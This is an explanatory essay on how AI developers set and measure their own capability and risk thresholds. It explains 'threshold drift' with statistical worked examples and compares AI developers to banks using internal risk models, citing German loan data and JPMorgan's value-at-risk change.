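# Risks of letting AI developers set and measure their own risk thresholds

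## How AI risk thresholds work and who controls them

A safety framework is a document that states in advance how dangerous an AI developer's models may become before the developer adds safeguards or stops. The developer names the abilities that worry it, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, describes how it will test for them, and promises certain precautions if a model turns out to have them. The level of ability that triggers these precautions is called a *capability threshold*. Governments set comparable limits for aircraft, medicines and car exhausts, but AI developers set their own limits and run the tests themselves.

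METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023. That September, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy, called the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed within months with a trial version of its own framework, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). (Both companies belong to the Forum, an industry body.) The if-then form was part of the attraction. The abilities in question mostly lay in the future, so a company had little reason to pay for heavy protection straight away, but starting only once a dangerous model existed might be too late. Promising in advance to add protection if a model reached a set threshold dealt with both problems.

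Governments turned the practice into an international expectation at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards. Each would assess whether its models had breached them. If no safeguard could keep a model's risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy it. Home governments would have input "as appropriate". The companies could change their approach if they published their reasons.

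A day later, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop shared risk thresholds of their own. In the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), Michelle Donelan, then the UK technology secretary, said that companies would fix the point beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would jointly set the points at which risks become severe. Companies have since made more progress than countries. In July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) still argued for common minimum thresholds, because each company had produced its own ad hoc and with little justification.

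Twelve companies had a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The number had more than doubled within the year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Six companies that had made the Seoul commitments had not published one, among them Mistral in France and Zhipu in China. Seven months later, the Future of Life Institute graded nine leading developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) and urged four of them (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu) to publish a full framework.

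The twelve frameworks differ a good deal. METR checked each for nine elements. Only nine frameworks contain capability thresholds, eight give conditions under which the company would halt development, and seven commit the company to *elicitation*, which means drawing out a model's best performance during a test. Without elicitation, a dangerous model can look harmless. All twelve include a procedure for changing the framework.

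AI developers came to set their own risk thresholds because they hold much of the technical knowledge and because AI changes so fast that an early law may lock in the wrong rule, a dilemma that Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe in *Trust but Verify* (2026). There was also no law setting such limits in 2023, and the US government was still relying on self-regulation in September 2026, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026).

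### One threshold from definition to safeguard

OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra in the summer of 2026 shows how risk thresholds work in practice. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which was more than a year old by then, covers three areas of ability (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and defines a High and a Critical threshold for each.

A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two descriptions. In the first, a model equipped with software tools can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened (well-defended) critical systems, without human help. Zero-day exploits are attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. In the second, a model given only a broad goal can devise a new strategy for attacking a hardened target and carry it out from beginning to end. Neither description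 contains a number, so whoever does the testing decides how many systems count as "many" and how much defence makes a target "hardened".

A cyber evaluation usually places the model, with tools, in a simulated network and records how far it gets. Anterola and colleagues cite a public test of this kind in which a complete attack on a corporate network takes 32 steps. They caution that a score on this test is not a direct estimate of how often a real attack would succeed, so someone has to judge what the result implies about real attacks. OpenAI ran internal evaluations of Astra in early August, before release, and also considered expert assessments.

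On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not "rule out" Critical capability in Astra, a judgement it announced the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI announced only that the evidence no longer showed that Astra fell short of the definition of Critical, not that Astra met it. The framework's definition leaves open whether a developer must show that a model has Critical capability or that it lacks it. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, but a company that required positive proof could have placed the model below the threshold based on the same scores.

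OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development, whether or not it plans a release. Safeguards are adequate if they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI decides whether they do. On 3 September, less than four weeks after the announcement, OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanies a release. Astra was its first model with a Critical rating for cybersecurity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026). So OpenAI can release even a model that reaches the framework's highest threshold, provided it judges the safeguards adequate.

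### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The Astra judgement was about what the model might be able to do. How much harm to expect from it and how much harm would be unacceptable are separate questions. A *risk threshold* is the level of expected harm, combining likelihood and severity, above which an activity is unacceptable.

Some industries have numerical risk thresholds. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares these figures with the practice of AI developers, who mostly use capability as a stand-in for risk. It adds that in aviation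 the regulator, not the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two kinds of threshold can be. Anterola and colleagues estimate the expected yearly harm from one type of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm that each success causes. The risk a model adds is the result with the model minus the result without it.

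In a hypothetical example, criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs $5 million, for a total of $100 million. A new model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4 per cent, which adds $200 million and brings the yearly cost to $300 million. If the developer offers the model only to vetted security teams, and this cuts the added harm to a tenth, the model adds $20 million instead. Its capabilities are the same in both cases, so it has crossed the same capability threshold. OpenAI's cyber thresholds contain no figure for judging whether either amount of added harm is acceptable.

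Google DeepMind comes somewhat closer to a risk threshold. Its cyber threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" but gives no number. California's law on frontier AI defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This definition covers severity but not how likely such an event may be.

Most frameworks contain another test, which the developer applies after adding safeguards. A risk threshold would fit naturally here, but this is where the wording is vaguest. In examples collected by the Frontier Model Forum, Amazon asks whether its safeguards "appropriately mitigate" the risks, and Microsoft asks whether its safeguards "effectively reduce potential harms". Two careful people could apply either phrase to the same model and reach different conclusions.

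One good reason to leave the number out is that estimates of AI risk rest mostly on expert opinion, whereas nuclear engineers can count decades of component failures. When Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical limit for biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support one, and they describe the inputs to their own cyber model as illustrative. But a developer that releases a model has accepted some level of expected harm whether or not it can say how much, and the difficulty of the estimate does not make the developer the right party to decide what level is acceptable. Even the Frontier Model Forum says that public debate and institutions that represent collective priorities should determine how much risk to accept in return for the benefits.

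### Four powers over a threshold

Control over a risk threshold consists of four separate powers, and a company can hold some of them without the others.

Whoever writes a threshold decides which dangers count and how much risk is too much. In the versions of the companies' policies that METR compared, Meta covers cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, while Google DeepMind also covers harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research and models that work against their developers' intentions. Small differences in wording can matter as much as the choice of topics. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, while Microsoft compares its models with the tools available now. As tools improve, the help that a given model adds shrinks by Microsoft's measure but stays the same by OpenAI's.

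Whoever runs the tests also has power over the result, because they pick the tasks, decide what tools and how much time the model gets, and choose the test date. Anterola and colleagues point out that developers often rely on their own private tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a model has crossed a threshold. Even if the threshold stays the same, a less rigorous test is less likely to show that a model has crossed it.

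Someone then has to judge the result, and the Astra case shows how much discretion that can involve. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the company's accounts of how severe harm could occur. OpenAI's leadership can override the group, a power the Future of Life Institute recommends removing. The same index found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

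Finally, a developer can revise its own rule. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023. This shows that the company can change the rule whenever it sees fit, though the number of versions doesn't show whether the revisions tightened or loosened it.

Banks, carmakers and drug companies also measure their own risks, but these powers are divided differently in their industries. Large banks may, with their supervisor's permission, use their own statistical model, called an *internal model*, to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. Carmakers in Europe need *type approval*, official permission to sell a vehicle model after a sample has passed prescribed tests. Drug companies run clinical trials and submit the results to a regulator. The table shows the usual arrangement in each industry.

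| Power | AI developer | Bank with an internal model | Carmaker in Europe | Drug company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the threshold | Developer | Regulators and legislators | Legislators | **Regulator and legislators** |
| Choosing and running the measurement | Developer, sometimes with outside testers | Bank, using a model its supervisor has approved | Legislators prescribe the test; the carmaker or a testing firm it pays runs it | **Company**, often after discussing the trial's design with the regulator |
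| Judging the result | Developer | Bank at first; its supervisor can overrule it | Approval authority | Regulator |
| Revising the rule | Developer | Regulators and legislators | Legislators | Regulator and legislators |

A drug company measures its drug's risks but does not set the threshold for approval. It pays for and runs the trials, and the regulator decides whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. A carmaker has less control over its tests, because the law prescribes the procedure. A bank is the closest of the three to an AI developer. Regulators set the required ratio of capital to risk, but the bank uses its own model to estimate the risk, so a lower estimate lets it hold less capital under the same ratio. An AI developer can also meet its threshold by lowering its risk estimate, and unlike the bank, it can change the threshold itself.

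## What threshold drift is and how it happens

*Threshold drift* is a change in a risk threshold, or in how a developer measures against it, that favours the developer and isn't matched by evidence that the risk is lower. Suppose an AI developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 100 or more on a test of dangerous biology skills, and its new model scores 105. If the developer raises the threshold to 110, the model no longer needs the safeguards. The same happens if the developer keeps the threshold at 100 but switches to a test on which the model scores 95. Either change is drift unless the developer has learned something suggesting that the model is less dangerous than it had seemed.

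If it has, the change is a *recalibration*, meaning that new evidence about the risk justifies changing the threshold or test. For example, the developer might run a trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with a model's help, and find that models scoring up to 110 make no difference to how far the novices get. The developer could then reasonably raise the threshold to 110, even though this also saves the company money. But the evidence has to support the full size of the change, and this trial would not support a threshold of 130.

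Drift also differs from fraud, which is knowingly making a false statement for gain. A company that invents a score of 95 commits fraud and also causes drift. But a company that switches tests and truthfully reports the new score may cause drift without lying, so an investigator who looks only for lies would miss it.

A related idea is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, lists four ways this can happen, taken from Manheim and Garrabrant. The simplest is that the measure only partly tracks what people care about, as when a basketball team picks players on height alone. Another is that people push the measure into a range where its old relationship to what they care about no longer holds.

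Goodhart's law covers only part of the problem. If a developer trained a model to refuse questions like those in the biology test, the score would fall while the model's knowledge stayed the same, which is the kind of drift Goodhart's law describes. But a developer can also cause drift by raising its threshold from 100 to 110, which doesn't make the test any less accurate.

### Telling drift from recalibration

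Outsiders often see only that something has changed. Four questions help them work out whether it was drift:

- Did the firm make the change before or after it knew the results?
- Does the change favour the firm?
- Is there new evidence that the risk is lower?
- Would the firm have made the same change if it had been costly?

The question about evidence matters most because it comes from the definition. The others can mislead if taken alone. A late change can be right, because people learn from results, and so can a change that saves money. Whether the firm would have made a change that cost it money is the hardest question to answer because it is hypothetical, but the firm's record helps. If a developer has thrown out three high readings because of faults in the test and has never thrown out a low one, it is probably looking for faults only when it dislikes the result.

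Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986) describes a case of this kind at NASA. Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, examined the rules for turbine blades in the shuttle's main engines, which did not cause the accident. NASA seems to have started with the US aviation regulator's practice of approving an engine for a given running time if two samples had each run twice as long without failure. A cracked blade counted as a failure. Cracks then appeared, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. Under the original rule, the limit would have been half that, less than 690 seconds, but NASA set it at 1,375.

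When anyone objected that the safety margin was gone, officials replied that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack, and half of that was 1,900. Two other turbines that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. Officials also argued that only a broken blade should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

NASA made these changes after seeing the cracks. The changes also suited NASA, because one of Challenger's engines was due to finish its flight very close to the new limit. NASA had some new evidence, since three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades and none had broken. Feynman accepted that cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them. But three engines could not show that cracks always would, so this was drift. He wrote "We have fooled ourselves" and did not accuse anyone of lying.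 He found the same pattern across NASA's flight reviews, where people often accepted a risk because an earlier flight had survived it.

### How drift happens

A threshold drifts most visibly when the company changes it. Developers set many of their thresholds before any model came near them, so once they have a real model to examine, they may sincerely believe the old threshold was too cautious, and they may be right. But a company has little reason to re-examine a threshold until a model approaches it, which is also when a higher threshold would be most convenient.

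A developer can also keep the threshold but choose a favourable way to measure risk against it. For example, it could test a model's biology skills with a written exam or with a trial in which novices do laboratory work with its help. Staff can reasonably dismiss an alarming exam result by arguing that exams overstate practical ability and only the trial counts, or an alarming trial result by arguing that the trial had too few participants.

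Even with a fixed method, the test conditions can determine the result. A model that solves a task in 5 per cent of attempts has a 40 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a 92 per cent chance in 50. An engineer who stops at ten because computing time is short isn't cheating, but the model will look much less capable than it would after 50.

Selective reporting is harder for outsiders to spot, since every figure the company publishes may be accurate. Staff naturally give the most space in a report to the tests they trust. If they stop trusting tests that give worrying results, readers will mostly see reassuring results.

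Finally, many results are ambiguous, and someone has to decide how to treat them. When OpenAI had doubts about Astra, it assumed the higher level of risk. A company that assumed the lower level could defend this as ordinary scientific caution, since scientists usually want strong evidence before they announce a finding.

### One model and five defensible tests

A worked example shows how much drift can come from choices that are each reasonable. Suppose a developer must add safeguards once its model's test reading reaches 100, and the model's true value is 105. The developer could use any of five test set-ups, which differ in the tools and time they give the model, and an expert could defend any of them. Each is unbiased, so its readings would average 105 over many repetitions. The readings follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of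 them fall between 95 and 115. The errors are independent, so a low reading on one set-up does not make a low reading on another more likely.

If the developer picks one set-up in advance and accepts the result, the chance of a reading below 100 is

P(one reading below 100) = Φ((100 − 105) / 10) = Φ(−0.5) ≈ 0.31

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given point. So even a developer with no discretion misses the danger 31 per cent of the time. If it runs all five set-ups and relies on the lowest reading, the model needs safeguards only if all five readings are at least 100:

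P(lowest of five below 100) = 1 − (1 − 0.31)⁵ ≈ 0.84

The smallest of five draws from a normal distribution averages 1.163 standard deviations below the mean, according to the documentation for the IMSL statistical software library. With a standard deviation of 10, the lowest reading therefore averages 105 − 11.63, or about 93. Smith and Winkler (2006) studied the same effect in business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates are unbiased with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates still averages 0.85.

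A team can bias its result without lining up five readings and picking the lowest. Suppose it runs one set-up and gets an unwelcome 108. It then checks the test carefully, finds a real weakness (every test has some) and runs a better version. If the next reading is 96, the team has no reason to look for weaknesses, so it stops. A team that works this way, with up to five set-ups, also gets a reading below 100 about 84 per cent of the time, and on average it needs fewer than three runs. Each improvement to the test may be correct, but the team biases the result by checking only the readings that would cost the company money.

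The statisticians Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, found much the same thing in academic research. Some researchers fix their analysis in advance, while others run many analyses and report the best, which Gelman and Loken call "fishing". A third group runs a single analysis but chooses it after seeing the data, and would have chosen another if the data had been different. Gelman and Loken think this is what researchers usually do. These researchers hear an accusation of fishing, know they did not fish, and conclude that they have no problem.

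Gelman and Loken discuss a study of arm strength and political attitudes in which a result was not statistically significant among American participants. The researchers removed two survey questions that they judged unreliable in the United States, and the result became significant. Gelman and Loken say that this decision may have made perfect sense, but that it depended on the data. An AI company that drops two test tasks after seeing a model's scores is also making a choice that depends on the data, even if the choice is reasonable.

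The figure of 84 per cent depends on errors being independent. In practice, five set-ups for the same model would share many of their tasks and probably the same staff, so their errors would tend to be in the same direction. If the errors of every pair of set-ups have the same correlation ρ, the lowest reading averages 105 − 11.63 × √(1 − ρ).

| Correlation between set-ups | Average lowest reading | Chance that the lowest is below 100 |
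|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 96.8 | 65% |
| 0.9 | 101.3 | 45% |
| 1 | 105 | 31% |

With a correlation of 1, the five set-ups always agree, so the developer gains nothing by choosing among them. But they can still all share the same error. The assumption that each set-up is unbiased is probably generous to the developer, because a broken tool or a badly worded instruction usually makes a model look weaker than it is.

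Choosing the lowest reading also matters less when a model is far above the threshold. With a true value of 120, a single set-up reads below 100 about 2 per cent of the time, and the lowest of five independent set-ups does so about 11 per cent of the time. The same five tests can improve the measurement if the developer uses all of them. With a true value of 105 and independent errors, the average of the five falls below 100 only 13 per cent of the time.

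The burden of proof makes a large difference even when the set-up stays the same. Suppose the developer adds safeguards only if it is 95 per cent confident that the true value is at least 100. It would need a reading of about 116, so a model with a true value of 105 would get safeguards only 13 per cent of the time. If the developer instead adds safeguards unless it is 95 per cent confident that the true value is below 100, it would withhold them only if the reading was under about 84. The same model would then get safeguards more than 98 per cent of the time.

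### When misreporting pays

Some firms do misreport deliberately, and economists have a simple account of when they will. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit is greater than what they could get by doing something else. For a firm that cares only about its average financial result, misreporting pays when

G > p × F

where G is the gain, p is the chance that someone detects the misreporting and F is the penalty. If a low reading lets a company release a model three months earlier and this is worth $100 million, a penalty of $500 million deters it only if the chance of detection is above 20 per cent. At 10 per cent, the expected penalty is $50 million and misreporting pays. The penalty would have to exceed $1 billion to change that.

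In this formula, a regulator can double either the chance of detection or the penalty with the same effect. Becker showed that the effects differ when people care about risk itself. People who dislike risk respond more to a larger penalty, while people who enjoy it respond more to a higher chance of conviction.

Penalties deter drift much less effectively than they deter fraud. A company is penalised only if someone examines the test and proves that the company did something wrong. Suppose an auditor examines half of all tests but can prove misconduct in only one in 20 of those, because the company's choices were all defensible. The chance of a penalty is then 2.5 per cent, so the penalty would have to exceed $4 billion to outweigh a gain of $100 million. If nobody at the company thinks they are doing anything wrong, they may not consider the penalty at all.

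### Colliard's model of banks and their supervisors

Banking has the most developed theory of this problem, because a bank that reports lower risk can lend more with the same capital. A bank with $10 billion of capital can lend $125 billion if it must hold capital equal to 8 per cent of its loans, and $200 billion if the requirement is 5 per cent. *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (Colliard, 2015) assumes that the bank knows which statistical model describes its loans best and the supervisor does not. The bank can report a more optimistic model, but this harms the bank more the further the model is from the truth. For example, the bank has to persuade the supervisor to accept the model, and may make bad decisions by relying on it. Colliard calls this a "hidden model" problem, to distinguish it from honest mistakes in modelling.

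His most powerful remedy is for the supervisor to charge a bank a penalty when its losses turn out to be unlikely under the model it reported. Suppose a safe bank has a 1 per cent chance of a very bad year, a risky bank has a 10 per cent chance, and the lower capital requirement for reporting low risk is worth $20 million a year to either. The supervisor charges $500 million to any bank that reported low risk and then has a very bad year. The safe bank would expect to pay $5 million a year and still gain from reporting low risk, while the risky bank would expect to pay $50 million and so does better to report its risk truthfully. The supervisor does not have to prove that the bank meant to deceive, so the penalty is useful against drift as well as fraud.

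Penalising a bank for underestimating its losses stops working when the competing models disagree only about extreme losses. Data on such losses are scarce, so a bank has the most freedom here to choose an optimistic model. The supervisor also learns too late that the model was too optimistic, because a bank that suffers such losses may already have failed and have nothing left to pay. Colliard gives the example of Dexia, which reported good capital ratios before losses led to its nationalisation. Penalising an AI developer for underestimating the chance of a catastrophe would involve a similar difficulty.

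Colliard considers several ways around this. The supervisor could rescue failing banks that had reported high risk and let the shareholders of other failing banks lose everything, which would give banks a reason to report honestly. It could require so much capital that even an optimistic bank would survive long enough to pay, though safe banks would then lend less than they should. Or it could reward banks for reporting high risk, which may be expensive.

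If penalties are impossible, the best option left is to make the capital requirement depend less on the bank's own estimate. The bank then gains less from an optimistic model, but the requirement also becomes less accurate, so safe banks hold more capital than they need and risky banks hold too little. Colliard is sceptical of a leverage ratio, a simple minimum ratio of capital to loans, because it restricts lending by the safest banks. This raises interest rates, which gives riskier banks more reason to report optimistic models and lend more.

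The later journal version of *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* adds audits, which a supervisor can use to discourage biased models. Because audits are costly, the supervisor does best to also make the capital requirement somewhat less sensitive to risk, which reduces the need for auditing. A national supervisor may do best to tolerate biased models when an international body sets capital requirements that differ from those the national supervisor would choose.

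One optimistic estimate is usually not enough to tell whether a bank made an honest mistake or chose the model that suited it, so Colliard proposes looking at many estimates together. Honest errors should be unrelated to how much a bank stands to gain from them, but if banks choose their models strategically, their estimates should be most optimistic where capital is scarce, demand for loans is high and supervision is weak.

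## Banks that calculate their own risk

Colliard's idea of looking at many estimates together works well for banks because they file thousands of risk estimates with their supervisors. The borrowers later repay or default, so economists can check whether the banks tend to underestimate or overestimate risk.

### From an estimate to an amount of capital

A bank lends mostly money that it owes to depositors and other creditors. Its capital is, roughly, the part of its funding that belongs to shareholders, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets the international rules on how much capital a bank needs. According to the committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), a bank can forecast its average yearly losses and cover them with the interest it charges and the money it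 sets aside. It needs capital for the rare years when losses are far above average, and the less capital it holds, the more likely it is to fail.

Under the first Basel rules, from 1988, banks needed as much capital for a loan to a safe company as for a loan to a risky one, which paid more interest. The Basel Committee tried to correct this with Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007. Banks could keep using a standard approach, which still set a fixed capital charge for loans to companies without a credit rating, or they could apply to use internal models, which based the capital for each loan on the bank's own estimate of the loan's risk.

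The main estimate is the *probability of default*, the chance that a borrower defaults within the next year. The bank uses this estimate to calculate a *risk weight*, the percentage of the loan that counts towards its capital requirement. The bank needs capital equal to 8 per cent of its risk-weighted loans, so a €10 million loan with a risk weight of 100 per cent requires €800,000 of capital.

For a loan to a large company, the formula is

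K = LGD × [Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) + √R × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD] × m

risk weight = 12.5 × K

where K is the capital needed per euro lent, PD is the probability of default and LGD is the loss given default, the share of the loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults. Φ has the same meaning as in the worked example of five tests, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. R measures how closely the borrower's fortunes follow the economy, and m adjusts for the loan's maturity of M years. Both depend on the probability of default:

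R = 0.24 − 0.12 × (1 − e^(−50 × PD))

m = (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b), with b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

The Φ term converts the default rate of an average year into that of a year so bad that it should come only once in a thousand years. Subtracting PD removes the average losses, which the bank covers in other ways. The factor of 12.5, which is 1 divided by 8 per cent, converts the capital requirement into a risk weight.

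A bank might make a €10 million loan with a loss given default of 45 per cent and a maturity of 2.5 years. If it estimates a 1 per cent probability of default, the formula gives a default rate of about 14 per cent in the very bad year, compared with about 10 per cent if it estimates 0.5 per cent. The resulting risk weights match those in the Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019).

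| Estimated probability of default | Default rate in the very bad year | Risk weight | Capital for a €10 million loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.0% | 92.32% | €738,560 |
| 0.5% | 9.8% | 69.61% | €556,880 |
| 0.1% | 3.4% | 29.65% | €237,200 |

Lowering its estimate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent saves the bank about €182,000 of capital, a quarter of the total, even though the borrower and the loan are the same. On €10 billion of such loans, the saving is €182 million, enough to support another €3.3 billion of lending at the lower requirement.

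Supervisors fix everything in this formula except the bank's estimates. Under the simpler of two versions, the foundation approach, the bank estimates only the probability of default. Under the advanced approach, it also estimates the loss given default and the amount the borrower will owe. The Basel Committee chose the once-in-a-thousand-years standard partly as protection against errors in these estimates. That margin helps a bank whose errors are small or go in both directions, but errors that nearly always make loans look safer than they are reduce the margin on nearly every loan.

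### German loans under two sets of rules

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used Germany's introduction of Basel II to test whether banks made such errors. Of the 1,603 German banks in the data, 45 large ones applied to use internal models. Each had to give its supervisor a plan for moving its loans to internal models one portfolio at a time, usually within five years, and the supervisor had to approve the model for each portfolio first. Approval often took time because a bank had too little data or the supervisor had too many models to examine. Once a portfolio had moved, all its loans stayed on internal models, so a bank could not pick out individual loans that suited it.

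So for several years, the same banks had loans under both sets of rules. They estimated probabilities of default for all these loans, but only the estimates for approved portfolios affected how much capital they needed. Behn and colleagues compared the estimates with the share of loans that defaulted in the following year.

| Year | Internal-model loans: estimated | Internal-model loans: actual | Standard-approach loans: estimated | Standard-approach loans: actual |
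|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1.53% | 3.05% | 2.65% | 2.57% |
| 2009 | 1.93% | 2.89% | 2.92% | 2.48% |
| 2010 | 1.99% | 2.30% | 2.64% | 1.73% |
| 2011 | 1.74% | 2.51% | 2.39% | 1.88% |
| 2012 | 1.60% | 2.13% | 2.37% | 1.93% |

The estimates that determined capital were too low every year, while the others were slightly too high. The gap was still there in 2012, even though the German economy was recovering from 2009. A recession could explain only one or two years of low estimates, since banks base their estimates on the past.

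The two groups of loans might have differed in some other way, so the study also looked at firms that had loans from two of these banks under different rules. Both banks were estimating the same probability, because a German borrower that defaults on one loan is normally in default on all of them. For the same firm in the same year, the estimate was 22 to 29 per cent lower when it affected the bank's capital requirement. Correcting a typical estimate by that much would raise the requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent.

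This comparison comes close to answering the hardest of the four questions about drift, which is whether a firm would have made the same choice if it had gained nothing by it. It is imperfect because banks submitted their estimates for the remaining portfolios while seeking approval for the models behind them, so they may have taken extra care. But if extra care produces higher estimates, that suggests the banks' estimates for their other portfolios were too low.

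The estimates were furthest off where a low estimate saved the most capital. In the quarter of internal-model loans with the lowest estimates, banks expected 0.06 per cent of borrowers to default and 0.53 per cent did, nearly nine times as many. In the quarter with the highest estimates, actual defaults were only 1.2 times the estimate. The risk-weight formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so slightly lowering their estimated risk saves a lot of capital. Banks with less capital also gave lower estimates for the same firm than banks with more. Behn and colleagues roughly calculated that if the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, 76 per cent more than they were required to hold. About €24 billion of this came from the loans that looked safest.

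However, larger banks, which could afford more experts to work on their capital requirements, gave somewhat higher risk estimates for the same firm than smaller banks did. The study suggests that the larger banks may have had other ways to save capital, such as lowering their estimates of loss given default.

### What the German banks were doing

Behn and colleagues found that banks underestimated defaults more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before it. The gap was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and about 1 point in 2010. Loans under the standard approach showed no such difference. Banks did not lower their old estimates once they were allowed to use them, as the estimated probability of default on existing loans did not change significantly when the loans moved to the new rules.

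A supervisor would probably have noticed a sudden drop in a bank's risk estimates for existing loans. New loans leave more room for judgement, because a bank can combine a firm's accounts with information that is harder to quantify, such as the quality of its managers. If a loan officer hears something worrying about a firm and leaves it out of the estimate, the bank can hold less capital without changing the approved model.

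Another, more innocent explanation is that borrowers in effect choose among the banks' estimates. Banks lent more to firms that their own models rated highly, and a firm that asks several banks for a loan may get the best offer from the one with the most optimistic estimate. That bank is then more likely to have underestimated the risk, even if every bank made its estimate honestly. This is a form of the optimizer's curse that Smith and Winkler described.

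Behn and colleagues think the people setting loan prices saw risk that the banks' estimates missed, because the banks charged the same firm about one to two percentage points more interest on internal-model loans than on other loans in the same year. I put less weight on this than on the default figures because the sample is small, at 1,677 observations, and the study had to infer the interest rates from other data.

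The size of the error differs slightly between versions of the study. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, an earlier working paper, reported that the internal estimates fell short of actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point and concluded that the reform had increased banks' credit risk. The summary of the published version, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, contains neither statement, but the paper still shows a gap that averages about 0.8 points over the five years, with a range of 0.3 to 1.5. The later version claims more narrowly that banks held too little capital for loans that were at least as risky as the others. It does not accuse the banks of outright fraud, and it leaves open whether the extra lending that followed did more good than harm.

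### Weakly capitalised banks

A fall in reported risk after a bank starts using internal models is weak evidence of manipulation by itself, because the Basel Committee set the formula so that these banks would need slightly less capital on average. A larger fall at banks that are short of capital would be stronger evidence. In *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013) looked for this pattern among 115 banks in 21 countries between 2004 and 2010.

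After banks received approval to calculate their own risk, their ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets fell by 0.029. For a bank with €100 billion of assets, that means €2.9 billion less in risk-weighted assets and €232 million less in required capital. The fall raised the average bank's capital ratio by 0.64 percentage points, when regulators were arguing over an increase of about two points. It was larger at weakly capitalised banks, in countries where supervisors had weak legal powers, and where one supervisor oversaw many banks with this approval.

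Mariathasan and Merrouche also looked at banks that later failed. Before the failure, reported risk rose at banks that used the standard approach, but not at banks that used internal models. At weakly capitalised banks with internal models, it fell. The models at weak banks were no worse in general than those elsewhere, which makes incompetence a less likely explanation.

### Trading risk and JPMorgan's new model

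Banks also measure the risk of the shares, bonds and derivatives they trade. The usual measure is *value-at-risk*, a daily loss the bank expects to exceed only rarely, such as on one trading day in 100. If the bank's model is accurate, its losses should exceed that figure about 0.6 times on average in a quarter with 63 trading days.

*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that banks' losses exceeded their reported value-at-risk more often in the quarter after their equity capital had fallen. This pattern was strongest when the whole financial system was under strain. Old data does not readily explain why the errors depended on a bank's own capital, although it can make any model too optimistic in a crisis.

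In January 2012, JPMorgan, the largest US bank, exceeded its value-at-risk limit of $125 million because its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, held so many credit derivatives. Senior managers temporarily raised the limit to $140 million. At the end of the month the office adopted a new model for calculating risk, and its own value-at-risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, according to the US Senate subcommittee that investigated the case. The office kept buying, and by the end of March the face value of its credit portfolio had roughly tripled to $157 billion. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

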